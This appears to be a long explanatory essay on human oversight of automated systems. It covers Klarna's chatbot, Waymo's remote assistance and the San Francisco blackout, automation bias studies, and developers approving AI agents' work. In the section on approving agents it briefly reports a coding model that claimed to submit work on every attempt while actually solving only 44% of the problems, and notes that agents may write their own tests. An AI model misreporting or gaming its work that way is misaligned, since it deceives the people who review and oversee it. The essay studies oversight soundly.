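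Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries, which is better evidence of good service than the share of chats handled. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

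Klarna changed its mind about removing the human agents behind the assistant, but it kept the assistant and went on expanding it. News reports often presented the change as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

### A right to reach a person

In a 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner, 87% of customers wanted access to a person. Customers can want this without wanting a person to handle every call. For example, someone may be happy to check a balance with a bot but still want to be able to reach a person when the bot fails.

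Some lawmakers have created a legal right to reach a person, separate from the right to have a person review an official decision. Since June 2026, European Union rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers using a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before they sign a contract, and in some cases afterwards. In December 2025, Spain passed a broader customer service law for large companies and suppliers of basic services. It entitles customers to ask for a person and sets a target of meeting 95% of these requests within three minutes on average.

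A right to reach a person is little use to someone who has to wait two hours, so a time limit matters. The regulator also has to decide how to count callbacks. If callers who accept a callback are counted as having waited zero minutes, as they are on SSA's line, a company could meet the three-minute target even if it didn't call them back until that evening.

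## Remote help for driverless cars when many ask at once

Driverless cars also refer some decisions to people. In remote assistance, a person at another location gives the car information or advice while the car's software continues to drive. This works well when requests come in one at a time, but a car waiting for an answer can block a traffic lane. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to far more requests than Waymo's staff could answer promptly.

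### From the car's question to the answer

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. He published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a driverless truck company. The companies describe much the same steps.

1. The car's software meets something it cannot interpret confidently, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo's cars may also send a request when the software could safely go ahead alone.
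2. The car sends a question, sometimes with a plan for a person to approve.
3. A dispatch system finds a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must have passed a test for that type of request.
4. The agent looks at what the car's sensors show and replies with a yes or no, or suggests a path around an obstacle.
5. The software checks the advice against the car's current surroundings, then uses, delays or rejects it. One Waymo car put off following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

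Waymo's reply to Markey puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". The software keeps working on the problem and usually solves it before the agent answers.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Six of the seven companies say they do not do this. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take over a car that has almost stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

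The distinction matters because signals take time to travel. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. With the longer delay, a remote driver would see the road as it was a quarter of a second earlier, and a command to brake would take another quarter of a second to arrive. In that half second, a car going 30 mph would travel almost 7 metres. When an agent only has to tell a stationary car whether a traffic light is working, the signal delay hardly matters, and the wait for a free agent matters much more.

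### When no answer comes

A car that gets no answer should be able to stop somewhere safe without help. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, and it usually means pulling over. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if an agent does not respond for any reason. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose the connection. But when answers were slow during the blackout, cars that had asked for confirmation at an unlit traffic light waited there until an agent replied.

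In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He suggests that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, in which a person has to be ready to take over.

### How often people help

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. About half of the agents worked in the Philippines. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars need an answer and how long each answer takes.

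*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents step in. Markey's staff argue that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replied that the figures were trade secrets and that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, which resolves most of them itself. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies count these events differently, so comparisons could mislead. Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

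Motional, another driverless car company, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but it does not show whether they need help less often overall.

Waymo reasonably argues that a request is not a failure, especially if the car would have managed alone. That is a reason to publish the number of requests and the number of answers separately. Without both figures, outsiders cannot estimate how large a surge in requests the agents could handle.

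### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities commission and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
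| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for help rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
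| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests piled up, and cars waiting for confirmation added to the congestion.

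Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of needing outside help, so many cars must have stopped more than once. News reports that more than 1,500 cars had stalled were therefore wrong. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. It had at first claimed confidentiality for the data. At a conference with the commission on 9 January, its representative said only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

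More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals. City records show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents, twice as many as Waymo knew of.

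The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA says staff were too busy to record everything, but also that it cannot cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the power cut.

The blackout overloaded two of Waymo's queues at once, one for questions from cars and one for people trying to get those cars moved. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling more than two and a half hours. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Meanwhile, emergency calls from the public were about 40% above average.

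Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which supports his view. After the suspension, cars already on the road still had to get out of the way.

### A toy calculation

Waymo has not published how many requests there were or how long each one took. This example uses its 70 agents and 3,000 cars, but every other figure is invented. If an agent needs 30 seconds for each request, the 70 agents can answer 140 a minute.

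Suppose that on an ordinary day each car in a fleet of 3,000 needs an answer once every half hour. That makes an average of 100 requests a minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number will usually vary by about 10 either way and will rarely exceed 130, so cars will hardly ever have to wait.

Suppose a blackout produces 1,500 requests at once. At 140 answers a minute, the last car waits about 11 minutes, even if no car asks again and the rest of the fleet needs nothing. If the other cars keep sending 100 requests a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes more than 37 minutes to clear.

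In a real blackout, cars request help repeatedly, because a car that gets past one dark traffic light soon reaches another. Suppose 800 cars are in the affected area and each requests help after every two minutes of driving. Even if all 70 agents help only these cars, each car gets an answer once every 5.7 minutes, driving for two of those minutes and standing still for the other 3.7. Eliminating the queue would take 160 agents. If the cars requested help at only one light in four, 47 agents would be enough.

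Blocked streets can make the delays worse. Smith noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others, so an agent might have to free the car in front before the one behind could act on an answer. He suspected that some companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests handle overload badly, but he did not know whether that had happened at Waymo.

The calculation shows the risk of planning staffing as if requests were independent, and growth can hide that risk. Ordinary variation partly cancels out in a large fleet, so the company in the example needs about 30% spare capacity with 3,000 cars but only about 21% with 6,000. The larger fleet looks cheaper to support, but a blackout would produce more requests and the company would have proportionally less spare capacity to handle them.

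"This is not an edge case," the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), noting that California often loses power. The cars could apply a clear rule to each dark traffic light, but Waymo's arrangements did not cover hundreds of cars meeting dark lights at once. This differs from the heavy tail, in which many different rare problems turn up one at a time.

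The invented claims office would have the same trouble after a flood. Hundreds of unusual claims could arrive in a week, but its reviewers can handle only 500 a month. The office could rank the claims to help choose which to review first, but the rest would still have to wait.

### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask fewer questions. It can now mark a district as blacked out, so cars there have more context and ask for confirmation less often. One staff decision can thus replace hundreds of identical ones. Waymo also gets an alert when requests about unlit traffic lights rise suddenly, so it can act sooner.

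At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents as well, but it gave no numbers. It would not commit to connecting the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software. SFCTA reports that the company had set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

Companies can also take cars off the road before the queue of requests grows too long. Zoox, a driverless taxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and can make fewer cars available, bring in more agents or move work to another centre. Withdrawing cars costs some fares, but unlike hiring, it can take effect within minutes.

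California's rules now require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials send electronic orders to clear an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the rules set training standards for remote assistants and expand companies' reporting of immobilised vehicles. The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but it does not limit how long a car can wait for a remote assistant to answer.

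The next problem to affect many cars at once may be something other than traffic lights, such as dead batteries. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that holiday gridlock on July 4, 2026, drained the batteries of idling Waymo cars, which then blocked traffic for hours. Quick answers from remote agents don't help a car with a dead battery. It needs a retrieval crew, and crews can run short just as agents can.

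### The school bus in Austin

Even a quick answer from a remote helper can be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so the law required traffic to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

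The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, and nobody crashed. The board's report describes the sequence of events, but the board had not yet determined the probable cause.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office considers the incident a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified when the advice is about what the car is looking at. This car had asked because its software was unsure, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply. If an agent instead suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the conflict.

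Markey's staff also ask whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, so the incident is not evidence against employing agents overseas. A delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain the incident, because the bus was stopped with its stop arms out.

The car had made the right decision before it asked for help, but the remote agent's answer led it to make the wrong one. Waymo could make this less likely by requiring a second agent to agree before a car drives past a possible school bus. Waiting another half-minute there does little harm, while a mistake could kill a child. Requiring a second agent at every dark traffic light would have doubled the work during the blackout, so the number of checks should depend on the danger and on how many other cars are waiting.

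Remote assistance explains only part of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company had already recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, and federal investigators later began investigating another incident in Austin, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The board has described an agent's mistake only in the January case.

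### Closed freeway lanes

Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it has a problem. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Another car had apparently tried to get past a police traffic break, in which officers slow or stop traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed the cars' performance.

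The department objected to how the cars drove, not to how agents helped them. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the cars had failed to recognise closed lanes properly. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the mistake will not trigger a request to an agent, so hiring more agents will not help.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. The second fault could matter in the next blackout, because police directed traffic in San Francisco when the lights failed, and a car that has been alerted to a power cut still has to follow an officer's hand signals.

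## Why human reviewers miss errors and what helps

The claims office example has so far assumed that reviewers get 5% of claims wrong, whatever the machine decided. Real reviewers usually see the machine's decision before they make their own, and many of their mistakes are machine errors they accepted. The detector sends them 875 claims each month, and the machine is wrong on about 125 of these. If the reviewers accept 60% of those wrong decisions and never overturn a right one, they let 75 errors through, and the office's monthly total is about 195 errors instead of 164.

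| Reviewers' behaviour | Wrong decisions accepted | Right decisions overturned | Silent errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get 5% wrong, whatever the machine decided | 6 | 38 | 120 | 164 |
| Accept 60% of wrong decisions, overturn no right ones | 75 | 0 | 120 | 195 |
| Accept 60% of wrong decisions, overturn 5% of right ones | 75 | 38 | 120 | 233 |
| Accept 60% of wrong decisions, overturn 10% of right ones | 75 | 75 | 120 | 270 |

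With no review, the machine makes 245 errors. If reviewers accept 60% of the wrong decisions, the monthly gain from review falls from about 4,600 to 1,500, at the costs used earlier (100 for an error and 4 for a review). If they also overturned more than about 7% of the right decisions, the office would make fewer errors without them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking, even when other evidence shows that the output is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes acting on wrong advice from failing to act because the machine raised no alert. A claims reviewer makes the first error by approving a wrong refusal, and the second by checking only the part of the file that the machine highlighted.

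*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions unaided, then could revise each answer after seeing one from CORA, a program that looks up medical texts and cites them. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

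Physicians switched to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they were right at first and CORA was wrong. The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians switched in 15 of the 23 cases in which they thought a citation supported CORA, and in only 2 of the other 25. These numbers are small, and the comparison is not randomized. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, and those who already found CORA convincing may have read its sources more generously.

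Other trials seem to find much less automation bias, but the difference can come from how the rate is calculated. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that a wrong AI answer led pathologists into error in only 0.2% of observations, but that percentage includes observations in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Calculated the same way, the dermatology figure would be 17 out of 736 (2.3%) instead of 17 out of 48 (35%). An organisation that wants to know how well its reviewers resist wrong advice should count only the cases in which the advice was wrong.

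### Anchoring on a suggestion

A suggestion can also influence how people look for evidence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people use online research to check long answers written by GPT-4. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Psychologists call the pull of an initial value or answer anchoring, and in this study it persisted after a search that could have exposed the mistakes.

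The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a larger experiment, with 2,784 people, as evidence that reviewers take shortcuts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed each participant ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", which the participant had to mark correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. A random half of the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

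When a correction took extra typing, people corrected fewer wrong figures, as the Safety Report stresses, but they also rejected fewer right ones. The typing changed the kind of mistake they made more than the number. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the half without the extra typing, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for who the participants were.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions printed at the bottom of every screen. The claims office's 60% acceptance rate is therefore plausible for errors that take some understanding to spot.

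Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with less favourable views were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Neither a bonus for the best 10% nor the accuracy of the first three figures made a clear difference. Those figures were all correct for some people and all wrong for others, so seeing the machine make early mistakes did not clearly make people more careful. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how accurate people would have been without them.

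### Lapses of attention

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured how attention fades. His subjects watched a clock hand that moved one step a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display reflects findings like these.

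The experiment's percentages don't carry over to office work such as claims review, because a clerk can take breaks and a claim is more interesting than a clock hand. The experiment is closer to the job of someone who spends an afternoon approving a computer's actions, nearly all of which are harmless.

### Rare errors

When errors are rare, reviewers also stop looking sooner and miss a larger share of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

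Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that the volunteers had got into a habit of answering "no" too quickly. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses went away. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers. An undo button may therefore help reviewers who click too quickly, but it won't help those who never saw the problem.

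In the claims office, 14% of the flagged claims carry a wrong decision, compared with 1.3% of the unflagged ones. Reviewers who look for mistakes in a random sample of unflagged claims are much like the volunteers who rarely saw a tool. If they missed 30% of the errors, the office would estimate its silent error rate at 0.9% instead of 1.3%. This is another reason to hide the machine's answer during these checks, because reviewers then make an ordinary decision on each claim instead of hunting for a rare error.

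Because of this effect, reviewers may catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as it improves and errors become rarer. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The total number of errors that get through can still fall, because the machine makes fewer. But an organisation should not assume that reviewers who caught 80% of an old system's errors will catch 80% of a new one's.

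### Time pressure

In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), cited by Beck and colleagues, participants saw a machine's prediction of whether a student would pass a course and had between 10 and 25 seconds to make their own. The less time they had, the more closely they stuck to the machine's prediction. Adjusting an answer away from a starting point takes effort, so people who run out of time stay near it.

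When reviewers have no time limit, slowness is a less reliable sign of care. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer caught more wrong figures, after adjustment for other differences, but also rejected more correct ones. A manager has reason to worry if a reviewer approves 40 files in ten minutes, but cannot conclude that a decision is right because the reviewer spent an hour on the file.

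### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill when they use AI comes from a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025). It examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, at four centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

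A fall of six percentage points is large, but the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to them. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier. Even with the system on, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, below the earlier rate, although such systems usually raise detection. Heavier workloads or a different mix of patients may therefore explain part of the fall.

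Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe what a better test would compare. The loss of skill is the difference between people who have used a tool and then lose it, and people who never had it. The Polish study had no such second group. They also split the long-run effect of a tool into two parts:

total effect = effect on first use + effect of getting used to it

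A tool might lower claims reviewers' error rate by 3 percentage points in the first week, then raise it by 4 points as they come to rely on the tool, leaving it 1 point higher than before. A one-week trial would measure only the initial improvement. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people start using the tool at different times, others stop using it at different times, and the rest either always or never use it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of such tools that they reviewed dealt with repeated use at all, so most of what researchers know about human review comes from people who are new to the tools.

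### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice from machines. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young members of the public from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. By the paper's count, the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of their trials and the cadets in 44.4% of theirs.

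Those last two figures overstate how often people turned down good advice. Kahn and colleagues count anyone who did not switch answers after correct advice as having rejected it. But the number of trials they report matches the total number of easy trials with AI advice, so it must include many in which the advice confirmed the participant's answer. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

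In the dermatology experiment, when a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician kept the wrong answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer at almost the same rate (35%). But CORA was right far more often than it was wrong, so ignoring good advice caused more than three times as many errors as following bad advice (61 against 17). Training that only teaches people to be suspicious could lead them to ignore good advice even more often.

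The cadets offer some hope that people can learn to tell the difference. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI hardly mattered to them. The public paid little attention to either factor. West Point's training may explain why the cadets responded differently, but they were also better at the task to begin with and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

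### Experts doing their own work

Many experiments on automation bias use online workers who are paid by the task and know little about its subject. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspect that this explains much of the bias. In the four reviewed studies that found little or no automation bias, experts did tasks that fitted their jobs. Most of the studies that found bias used online workers or gave experts unfamiliar tasks. A few found it among experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker.

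This is a reasonable reading, though it rests on about a dozen studies that differ in many other ways. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were experts answering questions in their own field, yet they abandoned a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Neither experiment involved the participants' own patients, for whom they might have taken more care.

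Expertise probably reduces automation bias without removing it, and it helps least with edge cases. A clerk who has judged thousands of claims for burst pipes may never have seen one for beaver damage, and would then have little experience to check the machine's answer against.

### When people with AI do worse than AI alone

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, the combination did worse than the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, and better when it was to create something. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was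 better.

This pattern makes sense if people are poor at judging when to defer to the machine. People who know the subject better than the machine can also tell when its advice is useful, while those who know it less well override good advice and accept bad advice. The average is less informative because it depends on which experiments researchers ran. In the studies from 2022 and 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect either way.

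Later trials with language models mostly fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Chanda and colleagues' counts also fit. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 cases, the physicians alone in 70.8%, and the physicians with CORA in 82.6%. If the physicians had copied CORA every time, they would have made 92 errors instead of 128.

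This doesn't mean that hospitals or claims offices should drop their reviewers. Maria's file lacked some of the facts needed for a decision, whereas an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either people or the model working alone. Much of the gain seems to have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models get more questions right, so reviewers are most useful when they can obtain information that was unavailable to the model.

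In most of the 106 experiments, a person decided every case after seeing the machine's output, so the results provide little evidence about systems that send people only the cases they are likely to judge better than the machine.

### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands. Companies often have a person approve its actions or check its work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the sample is narrow, but most were experienced programmers who used agents daily.

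The developers rarely watched an agent work. They set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with it, and reviewed the result, more closely when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reading every line is slow because the developer didn't write the code. Each fix may also change other parts of the code, so the whole review has to start again.

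Many reviewers therefore checked something easier. They assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, took passing tests as proof that the code worked, or skimmed summaries and function names. When they did not know a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent. One said he had reviewed every line of a feature and "they looked legit," but he had not known the language a month before he released it.

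Each of these shortcuts makes some sense. Good tests can catch mistakes that a tired reader would miss. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and the agent may have written the test itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a model that submitted work on every attempt, but an independent check found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues mostly gave agents small tasks. When an agent works for hours, there is more to review, and an early mistake has more chance to affect later work.

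In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argued that people asked to approve an agent's actions over and over do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. In The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, he said that such review "isn't necessarily the gold standard" because people are inconsistent. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compared approvers to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false ones.

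Amazon's alternative is to restrict what each agent can do and to hold whoever deployed it responsible for the results. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs record which agent acted and for whom. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, and other limits depend on the task.

Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, replies that Amazon sells services for running agents and would gain if customers stopped approving each step, but he accepts that the argument may still be right. A better objection is that Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the engineer in that incident had followed wrong advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. The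 dermatologists had a similar problem with citations.

The two positions are compatible. A senior engineer who reviews a change before release makes a few important decisions, whereas Brandwine was talking about a constant stream of small ones. He gave no measurements of how fast approval gets worse, but Mackworth's and Wolfe's experiments make his account plausible. Holding someone responsible afterward protects less than he suggests, because it doesn't restore a deleted database. Amazon's scheme prevents the damage by limiting what agents can do.

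### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers might be less swayed by an AI's suggestion if they made their own judgement first. In Ziadeh and Knoche's review, people who formed a view before seeing the AI's recommendation relied on it less, used the AI more appropriately and decided more accurately than those who saw the recommendation first. The radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial likewise had to read each scan before looking at the AI's marks.

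Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's gives reviewers only limited protection. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had done so, and many still gave up a correct answer. The order may also matter less when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested clinicians who received an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. *AI Consilium* reports that both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources.

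Judging a case before seeing the system's decision takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case. But it gives the office a record of both judgements, so the office can count how often reviewers change their minds and check whether the changes were for the better. It can't do this if reviewers only see a filled-in decision. The office could reserve the method for claims where an error would do most harm.

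Other ways of presenting the machine's answer have mixed results. Recchia and colleagues had some of their 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but not overall. Another option is to hide the machine's answer when the machine is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but led to more missed problems, possibly because reviewers took a hidden answer to mean that nothing was wrong.

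### Planted test cases

An organisation can mix cases with known errors into reviewers' work, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. This makes errors less rare and shows how many the reviewers catch. Wolfe and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2007 and found that short bursts of pictures with many targets, followed by feedback, helped people keep finding targets in long stretches with few.

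The claims office could plant 100 wrong decisions over a few months. If the reviewers accepted 60 of them, their true rate of accepting wrong decisions would probably be between 50% and 70%. Without such a test, the office might keep assuming that its reviewers perform at the level shown in the first row of the table above.

Planted cases test only the kinds of error that somebody thought of. If they are all misspelt numbers, reviewers will score well and still miss the broken definitions that fooled most people in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Real errors discovered later, for instance through appeals, make better test cases. Planted cases also take up review time, and the office has to remove them before they reach a customer.

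### Reasons and explanations

Asking reviewers to give a reason might make them think, but if only rejections need a reason, accepting takes less work. Beck and colleagues found that people respond to such a difference in effort. The obvious fix is to ask for a short reason either way, but their experiment didn't test this. It didn't test written reasons either, because the only extra work it involved was typing in the right number.

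The machine's explanations are a poor substitute for a reviewer's own reasoning. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, pictures showing the basis for the AI's advice did not remove the harm from biased advice. CORA's citations helped physicians accept good answers but also made bad ones more persuasive. A reviewer's reason is more useful if the reviewer has to name something in the file that supports the decision, because copying the machine's explanation is then not enough.

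### Fewer decisions

Limiting how many cases each person reviews should reduce tiredness and haste, although none of these experiments tested a limit in a real office. Paying for accuracy seems less promising, because a bonus made no difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

The office can often reduce the number of reviews with little loss by removing those that catch few errors. Of its 875 flagged claims, 475 are routine, and the machine is wrong on only about five of them. Reviewers who accept 60% of wrong decisions catch two of those five. If the office could stop flagging the routine claims, it would cut the work by more than half and lose two corrections. To make up for them, the reviewers would only have to catch 42% of the errors in the remaining 400 claims instead of 40%. In practice, a stricter detector would also drop some edge cases, so the office should check the claims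 it stops flagging.

The same reasoning applies to agents. A company can block some actions outright, allow the harmless ones, and ask a person to approve only those that are costly or hard to undo. Jarmak adds that an approval step must be able to stop the action. Some systems record a reviewer's objection and go ahead anyway.

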